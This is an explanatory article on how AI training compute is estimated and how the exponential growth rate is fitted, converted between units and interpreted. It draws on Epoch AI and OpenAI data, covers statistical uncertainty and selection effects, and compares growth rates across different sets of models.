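# Exponential growth models of AI training compute and what the growth rate means

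## Training compute and the exponential model of its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since the early 2010s it has grown quickly, and steadily enough that researchers usually describe it with an exponential model, in which compute multiplies by the same factor every year. The growth rate summarises this history in one number, which forecasters use to project the size of future training runs. Published estimates of the rate disagree. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that compute for prominent models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that compute had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Over five years, the first rate implies about 200 times as much growth as the second.

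### What the count includes

Training a neural network means feeding it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the target, and adjusting its parameters (the numerical weights on its internal connections) to reduce that error. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run.

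Counting only the final training run excludes the many versions that developers usually train and discard before they settle on a design. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of such figures, recommends ignoring those trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. It does count pre-training, the long first phase on a large general dataset. Chips work faster at low precision, meaning on numbers stored with fewer digits, but the database counts all operations equally.

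FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a peak speed near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format standard for training for the NVIDIA H100, a chip common in recent large training runs. To work out how much compute a model took, you also need to know how many chips ran and for how long.

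Some papers report only chip-time, such as "20 GPU-days" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip used for most AI training). Epoch AI compares this to measuring a journey in days of travel, because the distance depends on whether you walked or drove. Similarly, twenty GPU-days now provide far more FLOP than they did ten years ago.

Another unit, the petaflop/s-day, measures an amount of computation, though its name looks like a speed. It is the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which people usually round to 10²⁰. One H100 at full speed would do about one petaflop/s-day per day.

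### Two ways to estimate it

Developers rarely publish training compute, so outsiders have to work it out. One method starts from the design of the model. Running a single example through the network, the forward pass, takes roughly two FLOP per connection: one to multiply an input by a weight, one to add the product to a running sum. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass does two calculations in each layer, one for the layer's own weights and one for the error it hands back to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass did. A complete pass therefore costs about three times a forward pass, which gives

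training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of epochs

where an epoch is one trip through the whole training dataset.

For language models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, this is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the approximation and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation.

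The other method ignores the design and looks at the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It never gets close to 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, the current documentation for Epoch AI's database, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. It uses Image GPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time, and a V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying these figures by 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak speed and the utilisation are both guesses, since OpenAI stated neither the number format nor the utilisation.

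Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. For regulatory purposes, Erben and colleagues lean toward estimating compute from chip usage, arguing that companies guard their designs and datasets more closely. But when Epoch AI ran both methods on a handful of models, the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, using the compute that models of known size needed to score as well, or relies on secondhand reports about chips and training time, as it did for GPT-4. It labels each record by how uncertain the estimate is. With 90% probability, a "confident" value should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

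### AlexNet, both ways

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that did much to start the current era of deep learning, is a good worked example because its developers published enough detail to use both methods. OpenAI calculated AlexNet's training compute both ways.

Counting operations: the training set held 1.2 million images, and training ran through it 90 times. One forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. Each pair is two FLOP, and the backward pass triples the total. So

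1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. Its published factors multiply to slightly more, presumably because it rounded them.

Using the hardware: the developers reported five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI took the midpoint of 5.5 days, a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s per card, and a utilisation of 0.33 based on its own experience. So

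2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

which OpenAI gives as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two figures are about 7% apart. An H100 at peak speed would get through either amount in under nine minutes.

In its arithmetic, OpenAI uses "PF" for both a speed, as in "1.58 × 10⁻³ PF", and an amount of computation, as in the answer, "500 PF".

OpenAI's two estimates agreed less closely for Neural Architecture Search than for AlexNet. They were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for this Google project, which trained thousands of small networks to find a good design. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. An error of that size is tolerable here because training compute has grown by many factors of ten, though it would be far too large for most engineering purposes.

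### The exponential model

The standard model of that growth is

C(t) = C0·e^(gt)

C(t) is training compute t years after some starting date. C0 is compute at the starting date, e is the constant 2.718..., and g is the growth rate.

The formula means that, at every moment, compute is growing at a rate of g times its current level (in calculus notation, dC/dt = gC). For example, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year from there, it rises by 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year, 6 × 10²⁴ in the second and 3 × 10²⁵ in the third. Each increase is five times the last because it starts from a level five times higher.

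The claim is strong because it requires g to be constant, whatever the date and however much compute models already use. If g rose from one decade to the next, growth would be faster than exponential. If g fell as training runs became more expensive, growth would be slower than exponential and might eventually stop. Growth can be fast without being exponential, and exponential growth can be slow if g is small.

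Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

ln C(t) = ln C0 + gt

This is why charts of training compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies compute by the same amount. Exponential growth plots as a straight line on such an axis, and g is the slope, so a steeper line means faster growth. Moving the whole line up or down changes C0 but not g.

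Rough compute estimates can therefore still give the right growth rate if they are all wrong by the same factor. If every utilisation guess is 50% too high, every compute estimate is also 50% too high, which raises the fitted line but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that changes over time does distort the growth rate. If estimates were correct at the start of a five-year period and twice too large by the end, a true rate of 4.35x a year would look like 5x.

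Errors in the compute estimates for individual models can also be converted into time. When compute grows 5x a year, a factor of 3 corresponds to about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 to a little over two years. A "speculative" entry in Epoch AI's database could therefore be two years ahead of or behind the trend only because people outside the company that trained the model don't know what went into it.

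### Converting between units

Writers state the growth rate as g itself or in one of three equivalent forms. The annual factor, e^g, is the multiple by which compute grows in a year, usually written in the form "5x a year". The doubling time in years is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g. The number of orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) a year is g / ln 10, or about g/2.303. The last column of the table shows how much compute grows in five years at each rate.

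| Annual factor | g (per year) | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x | 0.35 | 0.15 | 24 months | 5.7x |
| 4x | 1.39 | 0.60 | 6.0 months | about 1,000x |
| 5x | 1.61 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | about 3,100x |
| 6x | 1.79 | 0.78 | 4.6 months | about 7,800x |
| 10x | 2.30 | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000x |
| 11.5x | 2.45 | 1.06 | 3.4 months | about 205,000x |

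The top row shows the two-year doubling that OpenAI found for models before 2012. This is close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The bottom row shows OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend.

A value of g = 1.61 means that compute grows 5x a year, an increase of 400% rather than 161%, because growth compounds continuously within the year as well as between years. The habit of reading g as a percentage comes from cases such as interest rates, where the error is small (g = 0.02 gives a yearly increase of 2.02%). The error is much larger at the rates in the table. Growth of 161% a year would multiply compute by about 121 in five years, while g = 1.61 multiplies it by about 3,100.

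Logarithm bases cause similar confusion. Growth of 5x a year has a slope of 1.61 on a natural-log scale and 0.70 on a base-ten scale. Mistaking 0.70 for a natural-log slope gives growth of only 2x a year, while mistaking 1.61 for a base-ten slope gives 41x.

Rounding errors in a growth rate compound over time. OpenAI describes its 3.4-month doubling trend as roughly a factor of 10 a year, but after five years, 10x a year gives half as much compute as a 3.4-month doubling time does. In their main results, Sevilla and colleagues list a slope of 0.2 OOM a year and a doubling time of 21.3 months for the years up to 2010. A slope of exactly 0.2 would double compute in 18 months, so the unrounded slope must be nearer 0.17. They give 18 months for the same era in their conclusion and 20 in their abstract. Calculations from a published rate should use the version with the most digits, which is usually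 the doubling time.

If compute grows 5x a year, then in half a year it grows by a factor of the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

### The current figure

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026, provides the most widely available current estimate, which is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The page also gives this rate as 0.7 OOM a year and as a doubling every 5.2 months, which agrees with the table. It reports that the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is consistent with this rate, since growing by four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year, equivalent to doubling times of 6.0 and 4.6 months. Over five years, the upper end of the interval implies almost eight times as much compute as the lower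 end.

A rough calculation from two models gives a similar growth rate. Epoch AI's summary lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet, an increase of nine orders of magnitude in a little under thirteen years, or about 0.7 OOM a year.

The check offers limited reassurance because its result depends on the end point chosen. OpenAI's comparison ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017, which used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. A line between those two systems gives a rate of about 12x a year. Epoch AI has also published different rates for different groups of models. Its *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x a year since 2010 for "notable" models, a broad group that includes influential and widely used systems of every size. An analysis it published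 in 2024 found 9.5x a year for notable language models alone between June 2017 and May 2024.

All of these figures use the same definition of training compute and the same exponential formula, but they are fitted to different models and different years. The figure of 5x a year describes a particular set of very large language models since 2020. How well it applies to AI training in general depends on how researchers choose the models and fit the line.

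## How the growth rate is estimated from a list of models

Researchers estimate the growth rate g by taking a list of models with known training compute and release dates, and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. It is harder to judge how reliable the slope is than to calculate it, because models from the same year can differ in compute by a factor of thousands and no list includes every model.

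### Fitting the line

For a model i that came out at time t_i and took C_i FLOP to train, the equation is

ln C_i = a + g·t_i + error_i

The intercept a is the height of the line at the starting date, ln C0 in the exponential model. The error is the vertical distance from the line to the model. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the a and g that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The slope comes out as

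g = Σ(t_i − t̄)(ln C_i − m) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date and m is the average of ln C_i.

In this formula, a model's influence on the slope depends on how far its date lies from the average date. For example, if 15 models evenly spaced over five and a quarter years give a growth rate of 11.5x a year, and the compute figure for the last one turns out to be ten times too high, correcting it lowers the rate to 9.9x. The same correction to the middle model lowers the whole line slightly but doesn't change its slope.

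Fitting a line to the logarithm of training compute gives a model ten times above the line the same weight as one ten times below it. If the curve were fitted to raw FLOP, the few largest models would almost entirely determine the result, since a 10% error on a model of 10²⁵ FLOP is about two million times the compute used to train AlexNet.

Much of the error term is real variation in how much compute developers use. OpenAI estimated that training the original transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, published later that year, took roughly 1,600, or about 18,000 times as much. The error term also includes mistakes in the compute estimates and any gap between when a developer trained a model and when it published the result.

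In Sevilla and colleagues' fit for 2012 to 2022, release date accounts for 58% of the variation in log compute. If the models are spread fairly evenly over the decade, the remaining variation corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 OOM around the fitted line. A typical model therefore used about 30 times more or 30 times less compute than the line predicts for its date.

### How precise the slope is

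If the errors are independent of one another and have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is σ/√Σ(t_i − t̄)². For n models spread evenly over W years, the average squared distance from the middle of the window is W²/12, which gives

standard error of g ≈ σ√12 / (W√n)

With σ = 1 OOM and n = 50 models over ten years, the standard error is 0.049 OOM a year. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, or 0.081 OOM, which is a factor of about 1.2. An estimate of 5x a year would have an interval of 4.2x to 6x. If the same 50 models covered only two years, the standard error would be 0.245 OOM a year and the factor about 2.5, so the interval around 5x would run from 2x to almost 13x.

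Lengthening the time window improves the growth rate estimate more than adding models does. Halving the standard error takes four times as many models over the same window, or the same number of models spread over twice as many years. In practice a longer window also includes more models, so if developers release them at a steady pace, a window about 60% longer is enough to halve the standard error.

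Most published intervals come from bootstrapping, which replaces the formula with repeated simulation. The researcher draws n models at random from a list of n, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all. They fit a line to this new list, record the slope, and repeat many times. The middle 90% of the recorded slopes is the 90% interval. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it shows how much the estimated slope depends on which models happened to be in the list.

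Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 such lists and reported 95% intervals. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn so that halving was as likely as doubling. They chose a factor of two because it matched the differences they had seen when they estimated the same model's compute in two ways. Independent errors of this size hardly affect the interval because the models themselves differ much more. The random factor has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM, and adding it to a scatter of 1.5 OOM widens the interval by less than 1%.

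Growth estimates are much less certain when the window is short. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 and found growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That is a factor of about 2.8 either way, slightly wider than in the two-year example above. Its fit to all 333 notable models since 2010 gives 4.1x a year, with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. This longer fit has a mean squared error of 3.27. If the logarithms are base ten, as the width of the intervals suggests, the scatter is 1.8 OOM, and the formula gives the same factor of 2.8 for the shorter window with about 100 models.

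Epoch AI took the closeness of 4.4x and 4.1x as a sign that the trend had held, but noted that the first interval was wide. The evidence is weak because two years of data weren't enough to distinguish growth of 1.5x a year from growth of 11.8x. Growth of 1.5x is a doubling every 20 months, not far from Moore's law, while 11.8x is a doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI published in 2018.

Very short lists give less reliable estimates. When Epoch AI fitted a line to just OpenAI's five main GPT models, it got 10.9x a year with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, and it recommended using the company's full list of models instead.

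Comparing one year with the next has the same weakness. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, reports that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the first jump to the arrival of large language models and uses 1.35x as its growth rate. Over both years, the median rose 64-fold, or 8x a year. With 50 models in each year and a scatter of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the ratio of two yearly medians would have a 90% margin of error of about a factor of 4 in either direction from chance alone. The 1.35x figure is therefore compatible with steady growth of 5x a year.

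### Why the intervals are too narrow

The formula and the ordinary bootstrap both require independent errors, meaning that whether one model lies above the line doesn't help predict whether the next one does. The errors for AI models are often not independent. One company trains several models on the same cluster with the same budget, and many companies scale up at once when a new generation of chips arrives or investors provide more money.

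Fine-tuned models are an extreme case. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, and a fine-tuned model's compute figure in Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to train the original model. Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM language model, would therefore add a second point to a regression for what was mostly one training run. To avoid this, Epoch AI removed separately fine-tuned models when it compared compute trends in China and elsewhere. The problem could be large in an unfiltered list, since Epoch AI names a base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in its database.

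A standard correction for dependence multiplies the variance of the slope by 1 + (m − 1)ρ when models come in groups of m at about the same date and errors within a group have correlation ρ. If the 50 models in the earlier example came in ten groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple, as if the list had only 17 models. The 90% margin would grow from 1.2 to 1.4 for the ten-year window and from 2.5 to 5 for the two-year one. Nobody knows the right correlation for AI models, so these figures are illustrative.

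Errors can also persist over time. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied this problem in the costs of 53 technologies, such as solar panels. The usual regression treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a good year has no effect on the next. They replaced it with a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock. Each year starts from the previous year's level, so shocks accumulate. The random walk forecast costs more accurately on average than the regression, especially over short periods. Farmer and Lafond also cite earlier studies which found that forecast intervals based on the scatter around a fitted line were too narrow.

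Compute could plausibly behave the same way, because a company that builds an unusually large cluster keeps it, and its rivals respond. Suppose the general level of compute receives a random shock each year with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, a factor of about 1.6. Someone with perfect data on every model would still face a 90% margin of error of a factor of about 1.3 on the ten-year growth rate, because the shocks in those years could have been different. Adding models to the list does not reduce this margin. Published intervals look most precise for long windows with hundreds of models, but those intervals are also the most likely to leave out the larger part of the uncertainty.

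### OpenAI's 2018 estimate and a larger dataset

We can see these problems in real data by comparing OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months with the roughly six months estimated by Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI looked for results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. It found 15 systems. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), OpenAI's original post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and the line in its chart had a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months.

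Sevilla and colleagues compiled a list of 123 models dating back to 1952. To find out why their estimate differed from OpenAI's, they cut the list down to the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017. They also fitted the later years separately. The table shows 95% intervals.

| Fit | Models | Period | Doubling time | Annual factor |
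|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's period | 31 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 9.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, later years | 62 | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 6.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, both periods | 93 | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 4.3x |

Changing the window raises the estimate of g from 1.46 to 2.25. OpenAI's estimate is 2.45, so the choice of years accounts for about four-fifths of the original gap between the two. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

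OpenAI's fifteen hand-picked systems are a poor basis for a trend, but Sevilla and colleagues assembled a list twice as long under different rules and found nearly the same growth rate for the same years, which supports OpenAI's estimate. The check is not fully independent, because they drew partly on earlier datasets and followed OpenAI's methods for estimating compute.

The refit's interval also runs from 3.8x to 19x per year, which is wide enough to include a doubling time of 5.7 months. The data for those five years are therefore consistent with compute growing at the same rate as in the whole decade, and with OpenAI happening to look at a period for which the estimate came out high.

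In the table, the doubling time is 3.7 months for the early years and 4.5 months for the later years, but 5.7 months for the two periods combined, longer than in either period alone. A slowdown from the first rate to the second would not explain this, because the combined figure would then lie between the other two.

A single line through all the data is less steep than the separate lines for the early and later periods because the later line starts well below where the early one ends. The early line reaches about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the later line starts that same month at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The slope of the single line therefore depends mostly on the distance between the two groups of models. From the midpoint of the early line to the midpoint of the later one, compute rises by about 0.6 OOM a year, a doubling time of about six months.

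The apparent twentyfold drop in compute within a month reflects which models were in the list, not a real cut by AI developers. A few very large systems, including the AlphaGo family, raise the end of the early line, while the later list contains many ordinary-sized models. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that either a single trend slowed or a separate trend of large-scale models split off in late 2015, and they prefer the second explanation. In either case, the difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months shouldn't be read as a measure of how much growth slowed after 2017.

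### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

A constant error moves only the intercept, so only errors that change over time bias g. If estimates drift from the true values by a factor of D over W years, the measured annual growth factor is off by a factor of D^(1/W). A twofold drift distorts it by 7% over ten years and by 41% over two. A longer list doesn't reduce this error, because drift comes from errors that many models share. The random factors that Sevilla and colleagues applied don't capture it either, because they drew a separate factor for each model.

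Changes in utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training uses, could bias the estimated growth rate. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics chips and 17% for ordinary processors. Suppose engineers got better at keeping chips busy and true utilisation rose from 30% to 50% over five years, while the researcher kept assuming a fixed number. The compute estimates would fall relative to the true values, and true growth of 5x a year would look like 4.5x.

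Epoch AI tries to avoid this by basing its guesses about utilisation on comparable models from the same period. That works as long as some developers report the real figure, but only 63 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have a recorded utilisation.

Even a constant error in utilisation can change the slope of the fitted line if it affects only some of the models. Estimates made by counting operations don't use a utilisation figure. Epoch AI notes that counting is often useful for older research, where details of the hardware may be missing. If hardware-based estimates are more common among recent models, and the assumed utilisation is too high, compute will be overestimated mainly for recent models, making the line too steep.

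Dates can also distort the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. A constant six-month delay between training and release moves every point six months later and doesn't change the slope. But if the delay grew by six months over a two-year period of training, the models trained in that period would have dates spanning two and a half years, and growth of 5x a year would look like 3.6x a year.

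### Missing and closed models

Selection works in much the same way. A list that favours large models equally at every date gives a line that is too high but has the right slope. OpenAI's rule of choosing systems that "used a lot of compute for their time" might meet that condition, but this is hard to check because OpenAI judged what counted as a lot.

OpenAI also published compute figures for six important results that had needed little compute, but left them out of its trend. Five date from 2013 and 2014, and the sixth is the transformer. Adding the first five would have lowered the early part of the line and made it steeper, while adding the transformer would have lowered the end and made it flatter. The two effects would partly cancel, but only because of when the papers appeared.

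Sevilla and colleagues removed models whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of their contemporaries. This excluded five of their 123 models, mostly from unusual areas such as poker. By default they kept the high outliers, because they were interested in the models pushing compute upwards. They had picked out the outliers by eye and then set a threshold to match. Removing so few models probably had little effect, but with this procedure a researcher's idea of the trend could influence which models are kept.

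A more serious problem is that the entry rules work differently for old and new models. One way for a model to enter their dataset was to have more than 1,000 citations, which take time to accumulate, so for models from 2020 onward they relied on their own judgement of which ones mattered. They also considered how a larger dataset would change the trend. Little-cited papers tend to describe experiments that use less compute, so adding them evenly across the years would lower the line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so the additions would be uneven. Before 2010, they would make growth look slightly slower. In recent years, they expected the additions to make growth look faster, because the largest models in their data had been growing more slowly than the rest.

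The current rules have a similar weakness. According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's documentation, a model now counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations. A model can also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher. The cost rule selects directly on the thing being measured. Hardly any models from the early 2010s would have met it, because researchers then trained leading systems on a few graphics cards, but many models meet it now. The rule therefore adds expensive models mainly at the recent end, which probably steepens the line.

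Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026, the database held 1,801 language models from 2018 onward, 131 from earlier in the deep learning period, and only 215 models of all kinds from before 2010. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The last few months of data therefore overrepresent prominent models, which are often large, so a fit that runs up to the present will tend to overestimate the growth rate. The overestimate should shrink as smaller models are added.

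The regression leaves out most models in the database because Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731. These gaps can bias the estimate because they aren't random. The companies that train the largest models often keep the details secret. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons for the slower growth they saw among the largest models.

An unrecorded large model makes the fitted line too flat. On a trend of 5x a year, the largest model of one year should take five times as much compute as the largest of the year before. If a company trained such a model and published nothing about it, the record would show no growth in the largest model's compute that year.

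Filling the gap with estimates introduces other errors. Epoch AI notes that developers sometimes disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI inferred the compute of leading 2024 language models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a closed model performs better per FLOP than the comparison models, this method overestimates its compute. If closed models' efficiency advantage grows every year, the overestimate grows too, and g comes out too high.

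One bad estimate of this kind has little effect on the growth rate. In a list of 50 models over six years, getting the last one wrong by a factor of 31 changes the annual growth factor by about 7%. A bigger problem is that the estimates for the newest closed models could all be wrong in the same direction, since researchers make many of them with the same methods and assumptions. If the last ten of those 50 estimates were each too high by a factor of 3, true growth of 5x a year would appear as 6x, and if they were each too low by that factor, it would appear as 4.2x. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 even in the records it labels "confident".

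## Which models the growth rate describes

Researchers would publish different growth rates even if every compute estimate were exact, because they fit trend lines to different sets of models. In 2024, Epoch AI used a single database to calculate rates from 4.1x to 9.5x a year, depending on which models it included. Over five years, the higher rate implies 67 times as much growth as the lower one.

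### Notable models and frontier models

The broadest set in common use is Epoch AI's notable models. For the 2024 fits, a model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. Epoch AI later raised the citation threshold and added a training-cost criterion. Under the current rules, "many users" means over a million a month, and Epoch AI's staff can also include a model they judge equally important.

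Only the cost rule requires a model to be large. Epoch AI's list of notable models from 2023 includes Swift, which races drones, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model that year, which took almost a billion times as much compute to train. The growth rate for notable models is therefore an average over well-known models of all sizes.

Frontier models are a much narrower set. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The model keeps that status after larger models push it out of the top ten.

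Sevilla and colleagues had used a different rule for the biggest models. They called a model "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. When Epoch AI applied this older rule to its 2024 data, it found growth of 3.7x a year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), compared with 5.3x for the top ten. Both definitions are reasonable, but over a decade the two rates would produce a 36-fold difference in compute growth.

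The likely reason is that the older rule selects a fixed share of models, while the top-ten rule selects a fixed number. If log compute follows a normal distribution, about 22% of models are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average, whether the list has 20 models or 200. But ten models are half of a list of 20 and only 5% of a list of 200. As the list grows, a model has to be further above average to get into the top ten, which makes the line steeper. Epoch AI prefers the top ten because it is less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and closer to what people usually mean by the frontier.

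Using the top ten rather than another cutoff has little effect on the growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 and got growth rates between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, a range that fits inside every one of the 90% intervals. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the top 20 includes every model in the top 5. It is still reassuring, because Epoch AI has not always used the same cutoff. In April 2025 it defined frontier models as the top five at release, and its current estimate of 5x a year describes the top five language models.

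A fixed amount of compute is a poor cutoff for measuring growth. Epoch AI now calls any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP "large-scale", a threshold that also appears in some AI regulation. Suppose models have a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude around an average of 10²¹ FLOP, and that average then rises tenfold. The average among models above 10²³ FLOP rises only 1.6x, because many of the models that newly qualify are just above the threshold.

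Fixed thresholds are more useful for counting models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81. It also counts models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and the median forecast for these stays at 14 to 16. The number of models above a legal threshold can therefore grow quickly even if the number near the frontier stays about the same.

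### The 2024 estimates

The table shows what Epoch AI found for each set of models. The doubling times follow from the annual factors.

| Models | Period | Annual factor | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 months |
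| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x | 5.2 months |
| Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x | 4.2 months |

These are 90% intervals, although Epoch AI labels the ones for the top language models and for Meta as 90% in its text and 80% in its summary. The frontier figure is an average over the whole period, and growth after about 2018 was closer to 4x.

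The intervals for notable and frontier models don't overlap, so the gap in growth rates is unlikely to come from chance in which models made the list. At these rates, the ratio of frontier models' training compute to that of ordinary notable models grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or roughly 40 over the whole period. The gap in growth rates was wider in the earlier data. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Projections from GPT-3 at those two rates would have differed ninefold on the largest model's training compute by the time GPT-4 came out, less than three years later.

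Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 428 notable models, using data up to September 2025, and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), although the headline above that result gives 4.4x.

### Language models catching up

The 9.5x rate for notable language models is the hardest figure in the table to interpret. Epoch AI attributes it to language models starting small, catching up with the largest models in other fields around 2020, and then slowing to the pace of the frontier. If that is right, the rate does not imply that developers of language models would keep scaling up about twice as fast as everyone else.

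OpenAI's GPT series shows how one developer's training compute can grow faster than the record while it catches up. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018. The largest model on Epoch AI's list at that time, an image-recognition network called ResNeXt-101, had taken about 480 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 became the largest model on the list with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That was 17,000 times GPT-1's compute, but the record had risen only 36-fold. The remaining factor of 480 came from OpenAI catching up with the largest models, which it couldn't repeat once it held the record.

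After GPT-3, training compute for language models could grow quickly only if a developer paid for a training run larger than any before it. Compute grew about 130x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate of 10.9x a year, based on the five main GPT models, falls between these rates and doesn't describe either period.

Restricting the fit to the largest language models doesn't by itself lower the growth rate. A single line through the top ten language models since June 2017 gives 10.0x a year, slightly more than for all notable ones. If the slope is allowed to change, it does so around June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021, and the rate after that is 5.0x. If the line can also jump at that date, the later rate is 6.7x. Epoch AI settled on 5x but said the evidence was also consistent with growth of up to 7x.

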